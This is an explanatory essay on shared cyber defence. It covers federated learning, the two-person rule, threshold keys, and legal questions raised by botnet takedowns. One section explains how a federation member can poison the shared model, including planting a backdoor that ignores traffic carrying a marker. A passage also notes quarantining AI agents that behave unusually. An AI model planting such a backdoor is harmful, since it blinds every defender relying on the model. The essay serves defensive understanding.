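BIS says the project found up to three times as many launderers, a figure that compares pooled cross-border data with rules at a single bank. Much of that improvement came from replacing rules with machine learning, which more than doubled detection before any bank shared anything. Fully federated learning found more launderers than pooling data nationally, but it did not reduce false alarms any more than machine learning at single banks did. It also tended to miss links between launderers, because each bank could apply the trained model only to its own payments.

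The best model found about 80 per cent of launderers when it could read all the payments across borders without encryption or noise, so these protections seem to have lowered the detection rate by roughly five percentage points. That loss is modest, but it depends on data with no missing entries, identical formats everywhere and laundering methods that never changed. In July 2025 BIS was planning trials under real conditions in a second phase.

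Swift's test of federated learning also used artificial data, consisting of ten million transactions between the participating institutions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. According to Google Cloud, a technology partner, each bank began with a model that Swift had already trained, and secure aggregation protected the model updates. The published result doesn't compare the shared model with one trained on pooled data, so it supports cooperation over isolation but doesn't show how much performance, if any, federation loses. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

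### A participant who poisons the model

Any member of a federation can send a false update. Suppose five hospitals have equal weight, and four honest ones send 1 as the update to one model parameter. An intruder who controls the fifth and wants the average to be −1 can send −9, because (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 9)/5 = −1. A subtler attacker could train the model to behave normally on every test but ignore traffic that contains a particular marker. All five hospitals would then miss that traffic, including those the intruder had never entered.

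The server can limit each update to values between −1 and 1, which would bring the average in this example back up to 0.6. It could also use the median, the middle value, which would still be 1. But the median discards unusual updates whether they are hostile or not. If one hospital is the first to encounter a new attack, its honest update will differ from the others, and the federation may discard the information its members most need. The participants in the CIC-DDoS2019 experiment lost the ability to detect an attack in much the same way through simple averaging.

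Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect, because the server has no access to individual updates and so cannot take their median. Hospitals can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that an update lies within the permitted range without revealing the update. This takes more computing, and an attacker who stays within the range over many rounds will still pass the check.

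### Data recovered from updates

An update can reveal the record that produced it. Suppose part of a model multiplies an input x by a weight and adds a constant, and the hospital trains it on a single account with 38 failed logins. If δ measures how much the model's error responds to the result, the update is proportional to δx for the weight and δ for the constant. With δ = 0.5, these are 19 and 0.5, and anyone who sees the update can divide the first by the second to get 38. Training on many records at once mixes them and makes recovery much harder, but BIS still lists reconstructing original data from updates as a risk of federated learning.

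Secure aggregation prevents the easiest version of this attack if enough participants are honest. In the example with three hospitals, A and B could work together to subtract their 4 and 7 from the total of 12 and learn that C had sent 1. Requiring a minimum number of participants helps, but a dishonest server could invent most of them, so each hospital has to check that the others exist. Even if the server has invented the others, differential privacy protects individual records if the hospital adds the noise itself, though this local noise reduces accuracy.

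### Attacks that appear only when someone links the records

Federated learning lets participants share what they have learned from past attacks, but it does not share evidence of the current one. An intruder who logs in once at each of ten hospitals, using a different stolen password each time, may leave nothing unusual at any of them. A better model at each hospital will not necessarily help, because the pattern is visible only when the ten logins are viewed together. The password reset and the large download likewise meant little separately.

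If all ten logins came from the same address, private set intersection could find the match. If the intruder varied the addresses, he might be traceable only by comparing timing, device type and the order of his actions across hospitals. One possible compromise, based on Project Aurora's hybrid arrangement, is for hospitals in each region to pool protected login records and for the regions to train a model together. This would still miss an intruder who struck once in each region. Hospitals could also keep their own raw records and disclose particular ones when a match justified it, but this works only if somebody notices the match and the records still exist.

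### A coordinator with too much control

The server in a federation holds no raw data, but it controls who may join, what the model looks for and which version everyone receives. A faulty or malicious model from the server would reach every member, as SolarWinds' updates reached its customers. If the server also collects protected records, it becomes what BIS calls a "honeypot", attractive to organised criminals, dishonest insiders and hostile states.

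As with other updates, each hospital can test a new model on its own recorded traffic before using it, though the tests may miss a hidden marker. The hospitals can also require the server to prove that it combined their updates correctly. Trask and colleagues argue that an outside auditor could check such processing without seeing the underlying data, which would avoid creating another overseer with access to everything.

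None of this guarantees that the purpose is good. The paper warns that someone could analyse people's online activity while keeping it perfectly encrypted and still use the results to manipulate them. A federation could likewise search for union organisers without exposing anyone else's email. Drexler's proposal for limited surveillance has the same weakness.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

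American companies share threat indicators partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they do. The Act lets companies voluntarily share indicators and defensive measures with each other and the government, and it shields them from certain lawsuits. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Federal agencies can also use what they receive for some other purposes, such as investigating identity theft and espionage, which leaves some room for mandate expansion.

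Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and a stopgap law then extended it past September. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave the expiry date as 11 December.

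The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep this provision, which would also define AI in the law and address its use for cyber security. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explained that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on free speech. Industry groups warn that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws.

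Sharing would not become illegal if the law lapsed, but each company's lawyers would have to reassess the risk, and some would probably advise waiting. The law also suits lists of addresses better than federated learning, where a hospital would have to ask whether a model update counts as a threat indicator. The hospital also can't assume that encryption takes patient records outside privacy law. BIS notes that encrypted personal data may count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key can trace them back to a person.

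Another American law will make some sharing compulsory. A rule expected to take effect in early 2027 will require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including health care, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). These reports will show one agency incidents across thousands of organisations without giving it access to their raw traffic. A report filed three days later is too late to stop an intruder who needs five minutes, but it may come in time to warn other hospitals with the same flaw.

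## Which defensive actions should need several approvals?

Suppose the hospitals' joint search finds the intruder, and one hospital has to cut off its pharmacy database. If an administrator can give that order alone, so can anyone who steals her password. Threshold approval requires consent from at least k of n designated parties, such as three of five senior staff. This protects the hospital from one dishonest, deceived or mistaken person, but collecting consent takes time, and some of the intrusions of 2026 took only minutes.

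### Nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with an American nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) states that the purpose is to prevent one person from carrying out such a step alone. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, missile silos enforce the rule physically by requiring two people to turn launch keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

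Two people could still conspire, so the military adds other barriers, including coded locks on warheads and a code that crews must enter before launching an intercontinental missile. Staff may depart from the safety rules in an emergency, but they still need a valid, authenticated order to release a weapon. The Air Force does not count an exercise as an emergency.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can give that order without the agreement of his military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule him. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The main justification for this arrangement is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

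The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint. *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use a third bomb without the president's express authority. Three years later, Harry Truman refused to give the military custody of the weapons because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Giving the decision to one person kept it from many others, but it also made the system depend on that person. According to the Federation of American Scientists, after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his nuclear codes in a pocket, and the FBI recovered the codes from a bin.

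The United States therefore has its weakest check on its most destructive decision. The need for speed is a reason for this only when an attack may be under way. Even then, responding quickly is risky, because American systems gave several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and a prompt response to any of them could have started a war. Critics of the president's sole authority mostly accept that he could not consult Congress while missiles were in flight. Some argue that he could consult it before ordering the first use of nuclear weapons, when he may have no such deadline.

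### The NSA's administrators and the internet's root key

Edward Snowden had worked for the NSA as a system administrator, a job that requires wide access to keep computers running. The agency had about 1,000 such administrators, according to The Washington Times (2013). After Snowden's leak, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that an administrator could access or move important information only with another administrator present. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security expert Schneier, quoted a report that server rooms now required a two-person team and that the agency had some 15,000 sites to convert.

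Five years later, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not properly implemented the rule at its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The inspector general's findings still included this weakness when Burgess reviewed them in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022). Sending a colleague along for routine work at thousands of sites is expensive, which may help explain the delay.

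ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, requires joint approval much less often. It has a master key for the root zone, the top level of the directory that computers use to find websites (the domain name system). The master key certifies other keys, which sign the root zone's entries so that computers can detect forgeries. ICANN keeps the master key inside tamper-resistant devices at two American sites, and its staff use it about four times a year in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers" from outside ICANN, who hold the physical keys to boxes containing smart cards. The staff need the cards of at least three officers to activate a device.

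An ordinary ceremony certifies about three months of lesser keys, so the company that maintains the root zone can sign its daily changes without gathering the officers. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff certified nine months of keys instead of three. The directory kept working, but ICANN briefly held keys that separate people were supposed to control.

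### How to divide a key among five people

A hospital could also divide a digital key among five people so that any three can use it. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a method based on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. This works better than cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one could make the rest useless.

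Suppose the secret is 11. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and uses them to make a curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret:

f(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each holder receives one point on the curve:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with a formula for the curve's value at zero:

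f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 42 + 16 = −23

Adding 17 twice gives 11. Any other three holders can recover the secret in the same way, using different multipliers. Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, because they cannot rule out any value. For holders 1 and 2, a secret of 0 would mean that the third share is 5, a secret of 1 would mean that it is 6, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Real systems use far larger numbers, as they do in private set intersection.

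To use the key with this method, somebody has to combine the shares on a computer, and an intruder on that computer can copy the key and never need the holders' consent again. Threshold signatures avoid this problem. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a secret key, which other people can check with a matching public key. In a threshold signature, each holder calculates part of the signature from their own share, and only that part leaves their device.

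In a widely used scheme called BLS, the signer converts the message into a number and raises it to a secret power. For a small illustration, suppose the message becomes 8 and all calculations keep the remainder after division by 103. Someone who knew the secret 11 would calculate 8¹¹, which leaves 23. The three holders instead use their shares as powers. Holder 1 sends 8¹ = 8, holder 2 sends 8¹⁴, which leaves 34, and holder 3 sends 8¹⁶, which leaves 13. The computer combining these parts applies the same multipliers as before, now as powers:

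8³ × 34⁻³ × 13¹ → 100 × 76 × 13 → 23

The result is a valid signature, and the computer never had the 11. The holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, so the complete key never exists anywhere.

The hospital's isolation service could refuse to cut off the pharmacy without a signature that requires key shares from several people. The signature would show that enough shares were used, but not whether the people who used them understood the order. An intruder who could replace the service's software could also remove the check.

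### What three-of-five approval achieves

Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of each holder's key, independently of the others. The chance that he gets at least three of the five is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. If each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time, the same kind of sum gives a 99.1 per cent chance that at least three can respond. On these assumptions, the rule is both safer and more available than a single administrator.

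The risk is much higher if one cause can compromise every key, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, all five holders might log in through the same account system, and whoever ran it could reset all their passwords. If the chance of such a failure is 1 per cent, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1 per cent, which is about nine times the 0.12 per cent risk without it.

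| Approvals needed | Risk if keys are independent | Risk with a 1% common cause | Chance that enough holders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 1.02% | 99.7% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 1.00% | 59.0% |

Adding two holders, so that four of seven must approve, would lower the total risk only from 1.11 to 1.02 per cent. Keeping the original five and halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to about 0.62 per cent. The hospital should therefore spend money on separate login systems and devices before it recruits more approvers. It should also choose approvers who don't all answer to the same manager, because that manager could order them all to sign.

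Holders can also become unreachable together, for example if the hospital's phones depend on the network under attack. If there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody can be reached, three-of-five approval is available only about 94 per cent of the time.

### Ronin and Bybit

Ronin, a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, held players' money in a "bridge" to the larger Ethereum blockchain. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $620 million.

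The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021 it also got permission to sign for a fifth, which belonged to a separate organisation, to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so an intruder inside Sky Mavis could get all five signatures. If the nine keys had been independent, each with a 5 per cent chance of compromise, the chance of losing five would have been about one in 30,000. The true risk was much closer to the chance of one company being hacked. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money.

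A hospital could easily make the same mistake. An approver might let a colleague sign for her while she is on holiday, and the colleague might still have that permission a year later. Delegations should expire automatically, and the approval service should count only one signature from each person.

The theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 was more than twice as large. The FBI again blamed North Korea. This time the signers kept control of their keys. Bybit prepared its transactions with software from a company called Safe. The thieves took over a Safe developer's computer and altered the website that Bybit's signers used. The site showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices displayed this transaction in a form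 that the signers could not readily interpret, and the signers approved it. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, later said he had not fully checked the details on his device.

More signers would probably have made little difference, because they would have looked at the same false page. The American rule for nuclear weapons addresses this problem by requiring both people to be able to detect an unauthorised step. For the hospital, each approver's device should read the actual command and show it in plain words, such as "isolate the pharmacy database for 30 minutes". The software on that device should come from a different supplier than the software that made the request. Otherwise one supplier's error could mislead every approver.

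### Approvers who do not check

Even when people can read a request, they may trust the machine that made it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, its users responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments showed that it was wrong.

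The same researchers and a colleague then tested pairs in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Two people monitoring the system together were as likely as one person to miss what the aid missed and to follow its mistaken advice. Training about the problem reduced how often people followed mistaken advice, but not how often they missed what the aid missed. The participants were students in a laboratory, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to error rates among hospital staff, but the result for pairs is a strong reason not to assume that a second approver will catch what the first has missed.

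Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced radiologists and 45 per cent for the most experienced.

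Attackers can exploit tired approvers too. In September 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. A defensive system that sends 50 approval requests a night could train its approvers to accept requests they should refuse.

The hospital can reduce this risk by sending approvers few requests and asking them to record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. It could also send occasional harmless false requests, much as airports add fake weapon images to X-ray scans, and count how many the approvers reject.

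### Is an approval worth the delay?

A simple calculation shows when to wait for a person. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, D the cost of the delay if it is, E the cost of acting on a false alarm, and c the share of false alarms that the approver would catch. Ignoring the chance that the approver wrongly refuses a genuine request, waiting is worthwhile if

c(1 − q)E > qD

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, wrongly isolating a receptionist's computer for an hour costs £200, and waiting 20 minutes for approval during a real attack costs £20,000. Even an approver who caught every false alarm would save an average of only 0.9 × £200 = £180 per alarm, while the delay would cost an average of 0.1 × £20,000 = £2,000, so the software should isolate the computer without waiting for approval.

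For the pharmacy database, suppose a wrongful isolation costs £100,000 and delaying a necessary one costs £200,000. An approver who catches 80 per cent of false alarms saves an average of £72,000 per alarm, while the delay costs an average of £20,000. An approver who catches only 20 per cent saves £18,000, so the hospital would do better without that approver. These amounts are invented, and a hospital would struggle to put a price on harm to patients, but they illustrate how a careless approver can be worse than none, by causing delay without preventing most mistakes.

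This calculation covers malfunction but leaves out misuse and capture. A manager who wants to cut off a critic's account might fake an alarm, and the number of past false alarms doesn't measure that risk. The hospital may therefore want several approvals for actions that would be valuable to a dishonest manager or an intruder, even when its software is very accurate.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and blast radius

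An organisation can avoid much of the conflict between approval and speed by choosing the approval rule for each action in advance, based mainly on how easily staff can reverse the action and how widely its effects could spread. CISA wants named staff to carry out pre-approved steps. Pre-authorisation goes further by letting software act without asking anyone at the time, as long as the stated conditions hold.

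| Rule | Kind of action | Examples in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised | Easy to reverse, affects few people | Isolate one ward computer for up to an hour; hold back an email attachment |
| Single approval | Reversible, affects a department | Isolate every computer at reception; suspend a doctor's account for a day |
| Threshold approval | Hard to reverse, or affects most of the hospital | Cut off the pharmacy database; search staff messages; widen the software's permissions |
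| Forbidden | Could kill patients, or would destroy the means of recovery or review | Disconnect an infusion pump; erase backups; alter the audit log |

Searching staff messages needs several approvals, even though it changes nothing on any machine, because a manager who reads a nurse's letter to a newspaper cannot be made to forget it. At least one approver should come from outside management, perhaps from a staff union. Actions on other people's computers do not fit the table because the hospital has no authority to approve them and may need a court's permission.

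To enforce the ban on disconnecting pumps, the hospital should give the isolating service no account on the pumps' network. If a pump has to come off the network, a nurse can unplug it and watch the patient. Unplugging pumps by hand also prevents one command from disconnecting all of them.

The security industry is moving towards a similar division. According to MeriTalk's coverage of a December 2026 event, the company Appgate is developing a switch that would automatically quarantine AI agents when they behave unusually. Organisations could keep people in control of mission-critical systems so that false alarms did not shut them down. Another speaker at the event recommended giving agents temporary permissions for each task instead of permanent access. Under this approach, a service pre-authorised to isolate machines would receive permission for a particular machine only after an alarm,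 and would lose it an hour later.

### The pharmacy at three in the morning

If an intruder reaches the pharmacy database at night, the hospital must choose between waiting for approval and risking cutting off the database by mistake. Splitting the response into smaller steps makes that choice easier. Software could have advance permission to suspend the suspicious account and to block bulk copying for 30 minutes, while wards could still look up individual prescriptions. That would stop many thefts without depriving patients of medicine. It would not stop an intruder who was altering prescriptions one at a time through several accounts. In that case, the hospital might have to cut off the whole database.

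Three of five people would have to approve that step. The five might be the duty pharmacist, a senior doctor, a nursing manager, the head of security and a counterpart at a neighbouring hospital. If each has only an even chance of answering within ten minutes at night, there is only a 50 per cent chance that at least three will. A rota that raised each person's chance to 90 per cent would restore the 99.1 per cent figure, but the hospital would have to pay staff to be on call. The approvers would also need a way to communicate that did not depend on the hospital's network, and the wards would need printed prescription lists to use during the isolation.

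If too few people answer, the software should be able to renew the narrow block but not extend it to the whole database. The number of renewals also needs a limit, because otherwise the software could keep a 30-minute block in place all night. Software that may isolate any one computer could isolate the whole hospital one machine at a time, so the hourly cap has to cover all its actions together. An intruder who learned how to trigger false alarms could make the software use up the cap by isolating healthy machines, and it would then have to ask a person.

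Reversing a defensive action should have its own approval rule. A nurse who urgently needs an isolated computer should be able to reconnect it without anyone else's approval, because an intruder with her password could then reconnect only that one machine. Switching off the whole defence should need several approvals, and so should changing the list of pre-authorised actions. If one administrator could add "cut off the pharmacy database" to that list, anyone with that administrator's password could add it and then cut off the database without further approval.

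## Who may act on machines that belong to others?

A hospital's approval rules cover only its own machines. Suppose an intruder sends commands to the hospital's network through a hijacked computer at a dental practice. The hospital could ask the practice to switch the computer off, but the practice might take days to answer. Breaking into the computer would be faster, but in most countries it would be a crime. Companies and police have faced the same problem on a much larger scale, because criminals control networks of hijacked computers whose owners mostly don't know about it.

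### How defenders break a botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that malware has brought under one operator's control. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a command server for instructions, such as to send spam or install ransomware. The malware usually finds the server by its domain name, so the operator can move the server to a new machine without updating the bots. Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server, so each bot keeps a list of other bots' addresses and passes commands on to them.

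A takedown is an operation that seizes or disables infrastructure used for attacks. The table ranks the common methods by how far they reach into other people's computers, from least to most.

| Method | What the defender changes | Usual authority in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a domain | An entry in the internet's directory of names | Civil court order or seizure warrant |
| Seizing a server | A machine the criminals own or rent | Warrant, or court order to the hosting company |
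| Redirecting bots to the defender's server | The destination of the bots' messages | Civil court order or warrant |
| Redirecting a peer-to-peer botnet | Address lists that the malware stores on victims' computers | Civil court order or warrant |
| Changing settings | For example, firewall rules on victims' routers | Warrant |
| Removing malware | Files on victims' computers | Warrant |

A server that receives redirected bots is called a sinkhole. It records the victims' internet addresses, which internet providers can use to warn them. But the sinkhole's operator has taken the criminal's place and may also be able to give the bots orders. To redirect a peer-to-peer botnet, the defender has to send the bots messages until their lists of peers contain the defender's servers instead of other bots.

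Seizing a botnet's domain leaves the malware on every infected computer. Sending the bots a command to remove it protects the victims more, but this deletes files on other people's machines, usually without the owners' knowledge.

### Microsoft's lawsuits

In February 2010 Microsoft showed that a private company could start a takedown. It targeted Waledac, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers that Microsoft thought could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, arguing that they had broken into its customers' computers and misused its trademarks. The judge heard the request *ex parte* (without the defendants present) because a warning would have let the operators move. She ordered VeriSign, which runs the directory of .com names, to disable 277 domains. Independent researchers disrupted the peer-to-peer part of the network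 at the same time.

The operators never came to court, and Waledac largely stopped working. But within about a year, a botnet called Kelihos appeared with much of the same code, and Microsoft went back to court in 2011 to take it down too.

Microsoft still uses this method. In September 2026 the same Virginia court let it disrupt EvilTokens, a service that sold criminals tools for taking over email accounts. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* reported that the operation seized about 50 websites and disabled more than 150 related domains. Cloudflare banned the scheme's projects on its own platform, and London police arrested two men.

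In the Waledac case, Microsoft supplied the evidence, a judge gave the order and VeriSign carried it out. Those roles were less separate in 2013, when Microsoft acted against botnets that used a program called Citadel. A court let Microsoft redirect the bots to its own servers, which then sent them new settings. Roman Hüssy, who ran a Swiss research project that tracked malware, complained that Microsoft had changed strangers' computers without their consent. He also found that about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 domains Microsoft had seized already belonged to researchers' sinkholes.

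### The No-IP seizure

No-IP, an American company, gives a home computer a name that stays the same when its internet address changes. A traveller can use the name to check a home security camera, but a criminal can use one to control bots. In June 2014 Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that two families of malware relied heavily on No-IP's free names, and that it had detected 7.4 million infections over the previous year. Microsoft identified more than 18,000 malicious names. The court, again without hearing the other side, gave Microsoft control of the directory entries for 23 No-IP domains.

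Microsoft planned to block only the malicious names, but its servers failed to keep the legitimate ones working. No-IP said the outage affected about four million names and 1.8 million customers. By that count, the seizure disabled more than 200 names for each one that Microsoft had identified as malicious. No-IP said it could contact Microsoft's executives directly and would have blocked the malicious names if Microsoft had asked.

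Microsoft returned the domains within days. In a settlement on 9 July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved with the malware, acknowledged that a technical error had caused outages, and expressed regret. No-IP agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. The other terms are confidential.

Kaspersky estimated that the seizure disrupted at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups the company was tracking. Still, working with No-IP could probably have achieved much of this without cutting off people's cameras.

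### Removing malware from strangers' computers

In early 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left web shells, small programs that let them return through a web browser. Many owners removed the shells after public warnings, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April. A federal judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove them. The FBI used each shell to send the server a command that copied the shell as evidence and then deleted it. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware. It tried to tell the owners afterwards.

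Since 2016, federal court rules have allowed one judge to authorise a search of computers across the country in hacking investigations where the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts.

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers that downloaded it lost contact with the criminals, and on 25 April the file uninstalled Emotet. European officers had placed the file on a server outside the United States, but computers in the United States also downloaded it, so police acting under one country's law changed software in another.

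In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, a botnet of about 700,000 computers, to FBI servers that made the infected computers download an uninstaller. If the uninstaller had crashed one computer in a thousand, about 700 would have crashed because of an operation their owners had never heard of.

Control of a botnet can be cheap. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an abandoned internet address that a version of the PlugX malware used as its command server. Up to 100,000 infected computers a day then contacted the address, which a criminal could have bought instead. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have tried to clean all the computers, but it left the decision to the authorities in each country. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers by January 2025.

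Some orders allow less drastic steps. In 2024 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted stolen and malicious files from home and office routers and changed their firewall rules to keep out Russian military intelligence. Criminals had infected the routers with malware called Moobot, and the Russian service had then taken over the botnet and used it for spying. The Justice Department emphasised that owners could undo the firewall changes once they had secured their routers. The department later got court approval for a technical operation against another network of routers that the same service had hijacked.

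### What happened to the botnets afterwards

| Operation | Machines | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Hundreds of thousands | Kelihos appeared with similar code within about a year |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Servers stayed vulnerable until their owners repaired them |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million | Criminals rebuilt it from November 2021 |
| Qakbot, 2023 | About 700,000 | A new version appeared in December 2023 |
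| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 in the US | Infected USB sticks could still spread it |

Most of these operations disrupted their targets only temporarily. Emotet was gone for about ten months and Qakbot for less than four, although Qakbot came back on a much smaller scale. In 2025, American prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader and claimed that he had kept attacking companies by other methods. A pause still helps a hospital that would otherwise have been hit by ransomware that month. But people who expect a takedown to end a threat will overestimate its benefits, and may accept more intrusion than a few months' pause justifies.

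The 2026 operations also left victims with much to do. In March, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, which had infected more than three million devices, such as routers and webcams, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The court-authorised operation disrupted the botnets' command servers, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Disrupting the servers does not repair the infected devices, so other criminals can infect them again.

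In June, police removed the SocGholish malware from 14,971 websites, according to Security Point Break (2026). SocGholish shows a site's visitors a fake browser update. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that warns victims, had counted 1.44 million compromised sites over three years. The cleaned sites were about 1 per cent of that total, though owners may already have repaired many of the others. CyberMaterial added that the authorities told owners to change all their passwords. An attacker who can still log in could infect the site again.

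### Who finds the target, who authorises the action and who carries it out?

The PlugX operation divided these powers well. Sekoia found the infected computers and controlled the address, judges decided what could be done to the American ones, and the FBI sent the command. Each could check or refuse the others. Sekoia could have acted alone but chose not to.

Large takedowns depend on many private companies. The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) lists 15 that assisted investigators in the March operation, including Google, PayPal and the Chinese firm QiAnXin. These companies contribute knowledge that no police force has, and they can do so without all being licensed to enter other people's machines.

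Companies sometimes act on other people's machines too. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike ran the sinkhole operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet dating from 2003, while American and European authorities seized its domains. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* credits this cooperation but doesn't give the number of infected computers or explain what legal authority covered CrowdStrike's part. These omissions matter because a mistake in such an operation could affect people who are not CrowdStrike's customers and never agreed to its terms.

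The operations also give the finder a lot of influence. A judge who has never seen a botnet must rely on the finder to say which domains are malicious, and a faulty list can mislead the judge and everyone who carries out the order. An organization such as Shadowserver could check the list, but only if somebody asks it to before the seizure.

### Do judges check claims when the other side is absent?

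American judges apply legal tests to these requests. A warrant requires probable cause and a description of what agents may search and seize. A company that wants an emergency order without notifying the other side must present specific facts under oath showing that waiting to hear from that side would cause irreparable harm, and must explain why it gave no notice. The order normally lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the party it binds can ask the judge to cancel it.

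These rules limit what a defender may do, but they are a much weaker check on whether its claims are true. In the No-IP case, the court had no opposing party or independent engineer to question whether Microsoft's servers could handle the traffic, and it became obvious that they couldn't only after customers lost service. No-IP corrected the mistake quickly because it had lawyers, angry customers and a business to save. The owner of an infected router has none of these and may never learn about the operation.

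Criminals seldom appear in court later, so the company usually wins by default. Google's 2021 lawsuit over Glupteba, a botnet of about a million computers, was a rare exception. Two of the Russians named in the suit hired a lawyer and contested the case, but the judge penalised them for trying to mislead the court. Requests that judges refuse often stay sealed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how sceptical judges are.

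Courts could examine these requests more carefully without warning criminals. Before authorizing the seizure of a legitimate company's domains, a judge could hear from that company in private. The court needed to test Microsoft's suspicion that No-IP tolerated the malware, though Microsoft might give that suspicion as a reason not to consult No-IP. A judge could also appoint a technical expert, as the surveillance court has been able to do in important cases since 2015, or require agents to try a removal command on a few machines first.

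Review by a judge is useful even when the judge is poorly informed, because the application creates a sworn record. If the FBI tells a court that its command deletes only one file, and the command then damages a server, the owner's lawyer can compare that statement with the result.

### The argument over hacking back

Hack-back is unauthorised access by a victim or its agent to an attacker's systems, or to third-party systems the attacker uses. In the United States, the main law against it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not victims who want to recover their files. The hospital can block traffic from the dental practice, but it can't log in to the practice's computer, even if the intruder has left the password exposed.

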